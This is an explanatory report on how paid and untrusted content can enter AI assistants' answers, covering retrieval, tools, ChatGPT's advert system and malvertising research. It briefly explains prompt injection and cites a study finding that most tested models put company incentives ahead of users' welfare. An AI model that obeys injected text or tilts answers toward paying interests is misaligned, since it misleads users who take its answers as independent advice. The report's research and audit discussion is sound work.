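# Keeping Advertising and Untrusted Content Separate from an AI Assistant's Own Answers

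## How paid and third-party material can enter an assistant's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary prose. They run on large language models, which learn from a vast body of text how to continue a passage and write a reply one short piece at a time. People ask assistants which hotel to book, which laptop to buy and what might be making them tired, and they tend to take the reply as independent advice. An assistant's *trusted voice* is the text it generates as its own answer.

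Much of what goes into an assistant's answer comes from elsewhere, including web pages, booking services, instructions that the user never sees, and possibly advertisers. A *paid placement* is any mention, ranking or display of a product that someone paid for. It can appear in a *separate slot*, a marked area outside the generated answer. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026), the major assistants with documented advertising used separate slots as of May 2026. A paid placement can also be a *woven advert*, written into the sentences of the answer, so that readers trust it as they trust the rest. An assistant has *answer independence* if its answer would be the same whether or not any advertiser had paid. Answer independence is hard to secure and to check, largely because outside material can enter at so many points.

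### From question to answer

When someone asks ChatGPT for nearby restaurants they would like, the software around the model first assembles the text the model will work from. This text usually begins with a *system prompt*, which gives standing instructions from the *operator*, the company that deploys the assistant. Users normally never see it. The system prompt may set a tone or forbid a subject, and nothing technical stops an operator from adding a line about which brands to recommend. The conversation so far comes next, along with, in many products, notes the assistant saved from earlier conversations. Qiu and Mei point out that anyone who can slip a brand association into these materials can shape every answer that follows.

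The next step is *retrieval*, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* uses a restaurant question as an example. If the saved notes show that the user is vegan and lives in San Francisco, ChatGPT may rewrite the question as "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" and send that to an outside search company, then send narrower queries after seeing the first results. The model's input therefore depends on the people who wrote the web pages, the search company that ranks them, and the assistant's maker, whose software selects among the results. OpenAI tells site owners that there is no way to guarantee top placement. Qiu and Mei describe a different arrangement, in which an advertiser's bid raises a document's score in the index. The bid then helps determine which documents the model receives, but the finished answer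 doesn't show that anyone paid.

The model can also call outside services, known as tools, to look up prices or make bookings. The text a tool returns is called a *tool result*. Many assistants connect to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The assistant's application acts as the host, and a connector inside it exchanges messages with a server, which anyone may run, including a hotel chain or an airline. Each tool comes with a description of what it does, so the supplier's text can reach the model both in the description, before the model decides whether to call the tool, and in the result afterwards. Under the specification, developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the host must get the user's consent before it invokes any tool. The protocol cannot enforce either rule, so whoever builds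 the assistant has to do so.

The choice of tool can matter more than anything the model writes later. Qiu and Mei give the example of a travel assistant that can query either Expedia or Booking.com. If it calls only one, the comparison leaves out any offers available only through the other, whereas a search engine that demotes a rival still leaves it on the page.

By the time the model writes its answer, its input is one long text made up of the operator's instructions, the user's question, several web pages and a booking service's reply. Developers train models to give these parts different weight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a statement of intended behaviour that OpenAI has since revised, set out a chain of command for the model to follow when aims conflict. But models learn to follow this order in training, and they can fail to follow it. *Untrusted content* is text from web pages,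 adverts, tools or files that neither the user nor the operator vouches for. *Prompt injection* occurs when a model obeys something in that content as if its user or operator had given the instruction. Promotional text can also change a recommendation without containing any instruction, for example by praising a hotel in convincing detail.

Pressure can also come from the operator. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the models they tested put company incentives ahead of the user's welfare in many situations where the two conflicted.

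Last, the application displays the answer, often with source links, maps, product cards and adverts that the model did not write. In ChatGPT's restaurant results, a Reserve button appears only where ChatGPT can match the restaurant to a listing from a supported booking company, so business partnerships affect what users see whether or not anyone has bought a placement. An advert added at this stage can leave the text of the answer unchanged, while material added earlier passes through the model and can come out in the assistant's own trusted voice. Where an assistant saves notes after a conversation, a brand preference that gets into those notes becomes part of the input to later conversations.

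### Who is doing the influencing

Qiu and Mei distinguish three possible reasons why an assistant might repeatedly name the same hotel first. The hotel may have paid the platform (*paid advertising*). The platform may own the hotel's booking service and favour it without any outside payment (*self-preferencing*). Or someone may have planted or polished text that the model takes in, without the platform's cooperation (*third-party steering*). The answers could be identical in all three cases, but Qiu and Mei assign disclosure as the remedy for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-preferencing, and platform security for third-party steering.

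The split depends on what the platform has sold and what it knows. A platform that sells a placement has a contract and an invoice, so a regulator can require it to tell the reader. A platform that favours its own service has sold nothing, so a "Sponsored" label would be false. Even an accurate label would do little for the competitor that lost the customer, which is why competition law is the better fit. When a third party steers the answer, the platform may not know about it and so cannot disclose it. The platform has to detect the material or limit what the material can do.

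Refusing advertisers' money therefore solves only part of the problem. An assistant with no adverts still reads the open web.

The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) is a major precedent on self-preferencing from ordinary search. On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google Search ranks services of its parent company, Alphabet, more favourably than similar services from others, in breach of Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for the largest online platforms. The decision covers nine services, including shopping, flights, lodging, translation and games, and carries a fine of 460 million euros (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). The test has three parts: Alphabet offers a service distinct from search within or beside the results, third parties offer similar services that Google also ranks, and Alphabet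 treats its own better.

The finding does not extend to AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, but part of the reasoning might. The Commission held that Google's sports panel is not part of the search engine proper, because Google fills it mainly with data licensed from selected suppliers and does not search all websites for it. Rijo argues that the same reasoning applies to any surface built mostly on licensed feeds. It is unclear whether a regulator will apply it to a generated answer.

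*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources behind Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini model, using 11,500 queries run in December 2025. Most of the large websites whose share changed noticeably lost citations in the generated answers, but Google's own google.com and youtube.com gained them in AI Overviews. This is consistent with Google favouring its own sites, but far from proof of it. The comparison is with another Google product, so it cannot show which sources an Overview would cite if Google had no stake in YouTube. The summarising system may also favour video pages for reasons unrelated to ownership.

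The boundaries between the three sources are also less clear than the remedies suggest. Qiu and Mei define advertising as paying the platform. A hotel chain that instead pays a consultant to rewrite its web pages so that models will use them, a practice called generative engine optimization, therefore counts as an outsider. This work can include adding statistics and citations to a page, which security tools built to catch hidden instructions are poorly suited to detect.

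### Measuring influence

All three sources fit one definition. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that a product is recommended with the intervention, minus the probability without it:

$$\text{influence} = P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here $x$ is the product, $u$ is the user's preferences, and $c$ is the situation, including the conversation so far. $\pi$ is the intervention, such as a payment that raises a document's rank, and $\varnothing$ means no intervention. The *do* notation comes from causal inference and means that someone actively sets the condition while the user and the situation stay the same, as in an experiment.

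If an assistant names a certain hotel in 20% of its answers to a given request, and in 35% once the hotel's owner has paid, the influence is 15 percentage points. In a thousand answers, the hotel appears 350 times instead of 200. None of the 350 readers who see it can tell whether their answer is one of the extra 150, and neither could an investigator who had only those 350 answers. The effect can be detected only by comparing answers produced with and without the commercial influence, and a test that does this is called a *counterfactual audit*.

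The definition measures the size of an influence but not its harm. Qiu and Mei accept that some commercial influence helps people, for instance by bringing up a relevant product they would have missed. The definition also depends on a baseline that may be hard to establish. Models give varying answers to the same question, so a single pair of answers isn't enough to show influence. For third-party steering, somebody also has to decide what the web would have looked like without it.

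### Four tiers

Qiu and Mei sort interventions into four tiers by what they act on, which can be near the surface of the answer or far below it.

*Product mention* is the most obvious form, in which the intervention changes which product the answer names, as in the hotel example. An auditor can at least search the text for brand names, though a name alone does not show that anyone paid for the mention.

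*Framing* changes what kind of thing the answer recommends. Someone asks how to get fitter, and the assistant may suggest a treadmill, a gym or a daily walk. Suppose that a certain brand appears in half of the answers that suggest a treadmill and in no others. If 20% of answers suggest a treadmill, the brand appears in 10% of all answers. Now the manufacturer pays for treadmills in general to come up more often, and the share rises to 40%:

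$$0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.10 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.20$$

The brand's mentions have doubled, though nobody changed how the assistant talks about the brand. An auditor who looked only at treadmill answers would find the brand in half of them both before and after the payment. Many of the additional treadmill answers don't name the brand, so they contain nothing that a label could mark as sponsored, and nothing in them shows that the daily walk was left out. Another of Qiu and Mei's examples is a question about fatigue, where a supplement maker would gain from an answer that focuses on vitamin deficiency and omits sleep.

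*Redirection of actions* influences what the user does next, or what the assistant does on the user's behalf. It might work through a suggested follow-up question, a default filter, or the choice between Expedia and Booking.com. Perplexity, an AI search company, sold sponsored follow-up questions for a time and has reportedly phased them out. Such an answer can be entirely accurate and balanced, and the user may still end up buying from the company that paid. To measure the effect, an auditor has to estimate what the user would otherwise have done.

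*Shaping of preferences* acts on the user over many conversations. After months of answers that treat exercise at home as normal, a person may ask for a treadmill unprompted. A test of that one conversation, with and without a payment, would find no influence, because the change has already happened and is now part of $u$, which the formula holds fixed. Only a study that follows people over time could detect it.

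A single answer can work at several tiers at once. There is less evidence for the deeper tiers. Qiu and Mei rate much of the existing evidence on framing, redirection and preferences as showing that such influence is possible, and they found little direct evidence of deployed commercial systems that shape preferences.

### Why a search page is easier to discount

Search advertising developed around slots, which are places on the results page set aside for adverts. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence, in which advertisers bid on keywords and the platform decides how many slots to offer, predicts how often people will click each advert, and runs an auction. The adverts don't change the other results, so a reader who distrusts an advert can skip it and use those instead.

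To show what changes with a generated answer, Feizi and colleagues asked ChatGPT how a computer's processor and memory interact, and then asked it to promote "laptop L of brand B" in its response. The second version kept the explanation and added a final sentence presenting Laptop L as optimized for this interaction. A sceptical reader could ignore that sentence and keep the rest. If the question had been which laptop to buy, the reader could not separate the advert this way, because it would have replaced another laptop in the answer and might also have changed the criteria for choosing one. Qiu and Mei's main point about adverts woven into answers is that even a reader who spots one cannot correct for it without knowing which product, comparison or evidence it displaced.

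Citing earlier research, He and Liu (2026) note in *Seeing to Think?* that generated answers compress several sources into one narrative. This can hide disagreement between the sources and make the answer look more coherent. A search page lists a hotel's own site and a critical review as separate entries with different addresses, but a generated answer may combine them in one sentence.

*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on Schneier on Security by a security expert and a data scientist, complains that paid placements in Google's results are sometimes indistinguishable from unpaid ones. The essay still predicts that assistants will influence people more subtly, because a conversation can address a person's particular doubts. It gives the hypothetical example of a traveller who wonders whether the assistant recommended a hotel chain on its merits or because the chain pays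 for every mention.

Citations give that traveller only a little to check. Grossman and colleagues found that an AI Overview draws on about nine sources on average and shows three unless the reader clicks for more. The ordinary results further down the page are a weak second check, because on average only 18% of the sources used in the Overview or those results appeared in both. A hotel may therefore appear in the Overview but not below it even if nobody paid.

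## Adverts shown beside the answer in current products

ChatGPT shows adverts in a separate slot under the answer. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had extended the programme to 89 countries by October. It has published its rules for advertisers, its help pages for users and an outline of the system that picks each advert, so outsiders can trace most of an advert's path from the advertiser to the reader. OpenAI has promised from the start that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but nobody outside the company can confirm this by looking at the screen.

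### Who sees adverts in ChatGPT

ChatGPT shows adverts to adults on the Free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month in the US at the time of Fortune's report (2026). The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no adverts, and neither do business and education accounts. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company keeps adverts away from people under 18 by using the age a person states and by predicting age from signals such as how old the account is, when the person uses it and what they talk about.

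Free users can turn off adverts, but doing so lowers their message limits and removes some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers don't have this setting, so to avoid adverts they must either pay for a higher plan or switch to Free and turn them off there. Users who turn off personalisation still see adverts, but OpenAI has less information with which to choose them.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bar adverts from conversations about subjects that could embarrass an advertiser, including weapons, gambling and political campaigning. They also bar adverts when the user seems vulnerable, for instance because of grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A passing reference to such a subject doesn't necessarily rule out an advert, so the system has to judge how central the subject is to the conversation.

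That judgement can be hard to make, for example when someone asks ChatGPT why they are always tired. If the system treats the question as one about a sensitive health condition, it should show no advert. But the policies seem to allow an advert from an approved seller of dietary supplements if the system treats it as a general question about sleep and diet.

### From the conversation to the advert

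In October 2026 OpenAI described how its system selects adverts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It uses these to find adverts that might match.
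2. A language model trained for the task interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks assess whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting, OpenAI's policies and the campaign's budget.
4. An auction decides the placement and the price. The language model does not set either.
5. A last check can drop an advert that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

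The advertising models and code are separate from those that produce the answer, so an advertising failure doesn't delay it.

Advertisers can influence the match by supplying *context hints*, which describe the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, these hints guide the matching but do not guarantee a place in any particular conversation. The system also considers the user's current chat, general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to adverts as well. Personalised adverts were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which OpenAI asks users before personalising adverts.

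The system that selects adverts may also read ChatGPT's own replies. A reply that suggests buying a treadmill could therefore help bring up a treadmill advert, even though the advertiser had no part in the reply.

OpenAI calls its auction a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It has not published the formula, but in the textbook version the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid $b$ by a relevance score $r$, and the highest product wins. The winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

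$$\text{price} = \frac{b_2 \times r_2}{r_1}$$

where 1 is the winner and 2 the runner-up. Suppose hotel A bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and hotel B bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. A scores 2.4 and B scores 2.0, so A wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50. In a simple auction like this one, A gains nothing by bidding less than a click is worth to it. A lower bid would leave the price at $2.50 for as long as A still won.

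If B raises its bid to $5, it scores 2.5, wins, and pays 2.4 ÷ 0.5 = $4.80, although A is still the more relevant hotel. OpenAI told users in its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that if several advertisers competed, it would show the most relevant one first. The current help page for users lists both relevance and bids.

### What the reader sees

The winning advert appears below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. In February OpenAI labelled adverts "sponsored". It now promises on its help page that they are "clearly labeled", but doesn't specify the wording. Its policies let it remove adverts that imitate ChatGPT's look or voice closely enough to confuse people.

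EconoTimes reports that OpenAI uses a separate model to write a neutral introduction for each ad placement. The introduction is outside the answer, but it may sound much like the answer above it because a model also wrote it for the same reader and conversation.

By default, the model that writes ChatGPT's answers can't see the advert. If the user opens the advert's menu and selects "Ask ChatGPT", the advert is shared with the model so that it can answer questions about it. Later chats may also draw on that conversation if the user allows ChatGPT to refer to chat history. OpenAI states that advertisers do not influence these replies either, but that promise is harder to keep because the advertiser's words are now in the model's input and could affect what it writes.

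### What advertisers learn

Advertisers receive totals, including views, clicks, spending and *conversions* (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants from visitors). OpenAI says advertisers never receive users' chats, memories, names or precise locations. If a user messages an advertiser through an advert, the advertiser sees only those messages.

A click can still reveal something about a user's conversation to the advertiser. Advertisers set context hints for each group of adverts and can add fixed tracking codes to the web addresses in those adverts. A clinic could run one group aimed at conversations about back pain and another aimed at running injuries, each with its own code. When someone clicked through, the clinic would know which group the advert came from, and so roughly what the person had probably been discussing. The inference is loose because hints don't guarantee which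 conversations an advert appears in. OpenAI said at launch that it would have guardrails against narrow targeting.

Advertisers also send information back to OpenAI. By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or aimed for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). To measure outcomes, advertisers install software that reports what people do on their sites, so OpenAI can learn which adverts lead to sales as well as which attract attention.

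### How the terms have changed

Adverts first expanded to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, after an announcement in late March. They had reached Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, and soon afterwards expanded widely across Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa. Several of the original limits changed over the same months. The February column below combines OpenAI's launch announcement with restrictions that TechInformed reported at the time.

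| | February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States only | 89 |
| People who are not logged in | No adverts | Adverts suitable for all audiences |
| Image generation | No adverts after an image | A test of adverts while ChatGPT creates the image |
| Health, legal and financial subjects | No adverts near sensitive or regulated topics | No blanket block on advice; sensitive conversations remain excluded |
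| How OpenAI tells users it ranks adverts | Relevance | Relevance and bids |
| Temporary Chats | No adverts | No adverts |
| Plus, Pro and business plans | No adverts | No adverts |

In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking adverts from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, the change that affects users most directly. At launch it had said that it would keep adverts away from "health", but the wording on its help page is now "personal health". An advert might therefore appear beside a general question about blood pressure, but should not appear beside one about the user's own illness.

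OpenAI has also clarified which sellers in these fields may advertise. In the US, it decides case by case whether to approve health insurers, hospitals, medical testing companies and supplement sellers. Eligible financial products include credit cards, mortgages and personal loans, but not debt settlement or credit repair. OpenAI has stated in its policies since August that licensed American lawyers may advertise too. Political advertising remains banned.

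These rules probably work best when a user's difficulty is obvious from the conversation. Someone comparing personal loans may be in serious financial trouble and never mention it. A system that relies only on what users disclose can't reliably distinguish that person from a comfortable borrower looking for a lower rate.

In September OpenAI clarified that it may decline adverts that conflict with its business interests or competitive position. This lets it keep rivals out of the advertising slot and has little to do with protecting users. The practice comes close to self-preferencing, although refusing to sell a rival an advert is different from demoting it in the results.

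Buying an advert in ChatGPT has become much easier. OpenAI began with a small group of advertisers, then added large agencies, and in May it opened a self-service system to American businesses. Magnite and PubMatic supply software through which advertisers buy space across many websites. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports, citing three people familiar with the deals, that these companies' customers can now bid for places in ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced the self-service system, it said it still controlled all decisions about delivery. It now has tens of thousands of advertisers and reviews adverts before they run, mostly by automated means.

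### Sponsored agents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced *sponsored agents*, a format the company is testing with selected advertisers in the US. After clicking an advert, a user can talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser, explain what they want, ask follow-up questions and then go to the advertiser's website.

*OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing this conversation as distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers and separate from the chat that led to it. The conversation is also labelled. The slot is still formally separate, but it now holds a whole conversation.

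That lets the advertiser do more than it could with a picture and a headline. A hotel's agent, for example, can ask a traveller why they are hesitating and respond to that doubt. The user knows at first that a business is behind the agent, but may give this less weight after ten messages of fluent, helpful replies inside ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published evidence on whether this happens.

The format also conflicts somewhat with the ban on advertising copy that could pass for part of ChatGPT, since a sponsored agent is a chatbot inside the product. Users have to rely almost entirely on the label and the separate conversation to distinguish the agent from ChatGPT.

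### How other assistants compare

Google puts adverts closer to the generated text. In May 2026, Qiu and Mei recorded that adverts could appear above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews. Existing search and shopping campaigns are eligible, and Google's usual auction ranks them, so a company's advert may appear inside an AI Overview even if the company didn't intend to advertise in an AI product. An advert within the Overview can still have a separate slot, but readers see it partway through the material they came to read.

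Schneier on Security noted that AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, was also showing more adverts by January 2026. Fortune reported that same month that Google had no current plans for adverts in the app for Gemini, its standalone assistant. A person may therefore see adverts beside an answer in AI Mode but not when asking Gemini the same question.

Microsoft's Copilot has carried adverts since 2024. It keeps them separate from the answer and links them to the conversation with what Microsoft calls an "ad voice", which resembles the neutral introductions in ChatGPT. Both companies have to make the advert feel relevant without making it sound like the assistant's recommendation, which is difficult.

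Perplexity began experimenting with adverts in 2024 and has reportedly phased out its sponsored follow-up questions. An assistant can also contribute to an advertising business without showing adverts beside its answers. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram.

Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of adverts. Qiu and Mei list three parts to the commitment: Claude will not show sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers will not influence its responses, and it will not include third-party product placements that the user didn't ask for. Users can check the first part themselves. The second has the same difficulty as OpenAI's promise, though Anthropic has less reason to break it because Claude has no advertisers to please.

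None of these companies had announced a market for sponsored text within the answer itself. As of May, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system with an open auction for placing sponsored content in generated text.

### What outsiders can check

A researcher with enough accounts or a panel of volunteers can record whether an advert appeared, where it was, how OpenAI labelled it and what the user had been discussing. Some figures of this kind already exist. In September, Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reported data on American desktop users, which also showed adverts becoming more common in conversations about retail. The gaming figure should not be generalised to ChatGPT as a whole, since it covers one subject that advertisers may find unusually attractive. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics,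 Data Shows* (2026) also used outside data and suggests that adverts in August were far from perfectly matched to conversations.

Academic researchers have started to study who receives the adverts. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of this question on the free and low-cost plans. The three researchers carried out the analysis with Encarnación, as an audit titled *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, for the 2026 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Independent work is valuable because OpenAI reports totals to advertisers and very little to the public.

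Outsiders have to take the company's word for other claims. They can't inspect the bids or the relevance scores, or tell from a conversation whether an advertiser received a copy of it. They also can't see why the system judged one conversation sensitive and another suitable for an advert, although they could test many similar conversations and look for patterns.

Answer independence is the most important of these claims, and it has two parts. The first is that adverts do not reach the model while it writes an answer. OpenAI's separate systems are a good reason to believe this, if they work as described. If the model has no access to the advert or the bids, the advertiser has no direct way to change the reply.

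The other claim is that advertising revenue does not affect how OpenAI trains and instructs the model. Running adverts on separate software does little to support this claim. OpenAI could earn more if ChatGPT suggested buying things more often, because those conversations would offer more openings for adverts. It could train or instruct the model to do this without showing it an advert or favouring any individual advertiser. OpenAI's published material contains no evidence that it has done so, and the company states that it optimises answers for what is most helpful. Comparing answers with adverts switched on and off would not settle the matter, because the same trained model might write both.

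In March OpenAI reported that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. This is mildly reassuring about the visible adverts, but it is not evidence about influence on the answers, since users would not lose trust over a change they had not noticed. Users may also suspect influence where there is none. Schneier on Security mentions ChatGPT users who believed they were seeing paid placements in its responses, a suspicion that is also hard for ordinary users to test.

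### Whether the boundary will hold

OpenAI argues that adverts help pay for free access to ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users and requires a great deal of computing infrastructure. People who dislike adverts can buy a higher plan or accept lower limits. OpenAI also says it doesn't optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. It has a commercial reason to protect the answers too, because adverts are worth little beside an assistant that people no longer believe.

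The argument about access deserves weight, because a student who can't afford a subscription may be better off with a capable assistant that shows adverts than with a much more limited one that doesn't. But adverts have raised modest sums so far. On 31 August OpenAI said its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. The amount per person who sees adverts must be higher, since many users pay for plans without them or live in countries where adverts had not yet been introduced.

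OpenAI aims for far more ad revenue than this, with goals of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Even if revenue had run at the August rate since 9 February, it would have reached only about $560 million by the end of August. Meeting the 2026 goal would then have required an annual rate of nearly $6 billion from September to December.

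Critics expect that pressure to gradually weaken the boundary. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that advertisers become a second, more lucrative group of customers, which gives the developer a reason to shape its users to suit advertisers instead of shaping the product to suit its users. *Ads in Chats* (Marschall, 2026) quotes Google's founders, who once expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards advertisers". It also notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called adverts "a last resort". Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and published a critical essay in the New York Times.

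Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first adverts harmless enough and compared them with the early adverts on Google and Facebook. He was more concerned that OpenAI's launch announcement reserved the right to add new formats and ways for businesses to interact with users. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* likewise treats the plain sponsored box as a beginning, on the grounds that the best advert is one people don't recognise as an advert.

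Events since then partly support Battelle's view. Within eight months OpenAI had allowed adverts near more subjects, placed them in image generation and started testing sponsored agents. In August it said it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes adverts that match the form of the material around them. But OpenAI has not announced any plan to sell mentions in the answer, and its public commitment to answer independence hasn't changed. The critics have been right so far about the direction of the product, but their central prediction, that advertising will reach the answer, is still unconfirmed.

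The value of a click may affect how these adverts develop. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click on a ChatGPT advert would have to cost about $0.26 to give shops the same return as Google search. One known account paid $1.72 per click. At that price, a shop earning the average $0.89 per visit would get back about 52 cents in sales for each dollar it spent. OpenAI cites an online retailer that earned three dollars for every dollar spent over 28 days. Each example covers only one advertiser, and OpenAI, which sells the adverts, chose the second, so neither is strong evidence about the typical advertiser.

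If Rijo's estimate is roughly right, OpenAI will have to charge less, show more adverts or make each advert sell better. Better matching could make adverts sell better without changing the answers. But a recommendation from the assistant itself would probably sell more than any advert shown below the answer, and OpenAI has promised not to let advertisers buy one.

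## How malicious adverts spread and why review misses them

Large advertising networks on the open web have screened adverts for many years, as OpenAI now does for ChatGPT, and researchers have repeatedly measured what the screening misses. *Malvertising*, the use of online adverts to deliver malware, scams or fraud, can reach people who visit only reputable sites. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) mentions a fake virus scanner that once appeared on the home page of the New York Times.

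### From advertiser to reader

A supplement seller that wants to reach a local news site's readers usually opens an account with a *demand-side platform*, which buys advertising space for many advertisers, instead of dealing with the site directly. The news site, called the *publisher*, offers its space through a *supply-side platform*, which sells for many publishers. Exchanges connect the two sides and auction the space while the page loads. Ad networks also acquire space from publishers and resell it, and one company may fill several of these roles.

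The advertising space on a web page holds only a piece of code, called an *ad tag*, until somebody opens the page. The reader's browser then runs the tag, which requests an advert from an ad network. The network either picks an advert to suit the reader's location and past behaviour or, if it has resold the space, replies with another company's tag. The browser runs that tag to request an advert from the other company, which can resell the space again. The last company sends the advert directly to the browser, so the well-known network at the start of the chain may never receive a copy to inspect.

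When a reader complains about an advert, the site often can't say who supplied it, because its contract is with the first company in the chain. Two people who open the page at the same moment can get adverts from different sellers, and staff who reload the page to investigate will probably see a different advert. The companies in the middle have much the same problem. According to Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026), no single participant sees an advert's entire path.

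Li and colleagues traced one such path in the summer of 2011, during a campaign that reached 65 publishers' pages. A popular games site dealt only with Google. The tag on its page first contacted Google and its exchange DoubleClick, which passed the browser to an outside ad network. The attackers had set up that network under a name one letter longer than a legitimate advertising company's. It displayed an ordinary picture and, in a hidden part of the page, sent the browser to a fake virus scanner that prompted the visitor to download malware.

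### The early measurements

That case came from a crawl by Li and colleagues. From 21 June to 30 September 2011, their automated browsers visited the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites every three days, loading each page several times to get different adverts. The browsers recorded 24.8 million distinct chains of hand-overs from one web address to the next. About 53,000 of the sites led to advertising.

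The researchers then built a detector that looked at short stretches of these chains and ignored the adverts' contents. Malicious companies tended to appear next to one another in a chain, and several consecutive domains with no known connection to advertising were a warning sign even if the attackers had scrambled their code. In data running into October, the detector found 9,568 malicious chains, about fifteen times as many as Google's and Microsoft's security tools found together, with a false alarm rate of around 0.1%. Hundreds of leading sites had carried malicious adverts, and attackers had infiltrated the largest networks. These counts were probably too low, because the automated browsers never clicked on an advert and so missed any scam that began with a click.

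For *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) collected 673,596 different adverts over three months. They checked them with a browser emulator that watches for hostile behaviour, 49 blacklists and a service that runs files through 51 antivirus products. About 1% of the adverts (6,601) set off at least one of these checks. This is only a rough guide to how often an ordinary person would have met malicious adverts. Some of the pages came from an antivirus company's list of sites that had misbehaved before, which would push the rate up. But the researchers counted a domain as malicious only if it was on more than five blacklists, and attackers could hide from the crawler, both of which would push the rate down.

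The share of malicious adverts varied widely between networks, and at some it was more than a third. Most of these networks were small, but one network supplied almost 3% of all the adverts in the sample and a significant share of the malicious ones. Popular sites offered no protection, as the 10,000 highest-ranked sites carried 76.6% of all the adverts and 82.3% of the malicious ones. Most publishers trusted their networks and added no filter of their own.

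### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Confiant monitors adverts as they appear in people's browsers, which avoids some of the tricks that fool crawlers. It analysed a sample of more than a trillion *impressions*, or single showings of an advert, from tens of thousands of websites and apps in 2025. One in 133 was dangerous or highly disruptive. If these were spread evenly, someone who saw twenty adverts a day would see a bad one about once a week.

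Some intermediaries let through malicious adverts far more often than others. Confiant compared the 13 supply-side platforms that handle most of the world's automated advertising. The worst platform's rate of security violations was 300 times that of the best, although attackers tried to run similar campaigns on all of them. Confiant concludes that the platforms differ mainly in how strictly they filter and how fast they react.

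Confiant sells protection against bad adverts, so it benefits if publishers are worried. It reports that 2025 had the highest rate of security violations it has seen. That trend is less certain than the gap between platforms, because Confiant began counting some kinds of threat it had previously left out, though it says its security rates are still comparable from year to year.

Infoblox, another security company, studies the problem through DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It can see which domains its customers' computers contact, but not what appears on the screen. Infoblox (2025) reported in August that 82% of its customers' networks had contacted domains belonging to malicious advertising technology. A single contact from one computer is presumably enough to count a whole organisation, so the figure shows how widespread the traffic is but is weak evidence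 of how many people it harmed.

Infoblox also argues that some advertising companies take part in the fraud. Its *Deniability by Design* (2025) identifies a group it calls Vane Viper as AdTech Holding, a company in Cyprus, and its subsidiary PropellerAds. Infoblox attributes about 60,000 domains to the group. These domains appeared in roughly half of Infoblox customers' networks and accounted for about a trillion DNS queries in a year. PropellerAds works for both publishers and advertisers and also resells web traffic, so it controls several links in the advertising chain.

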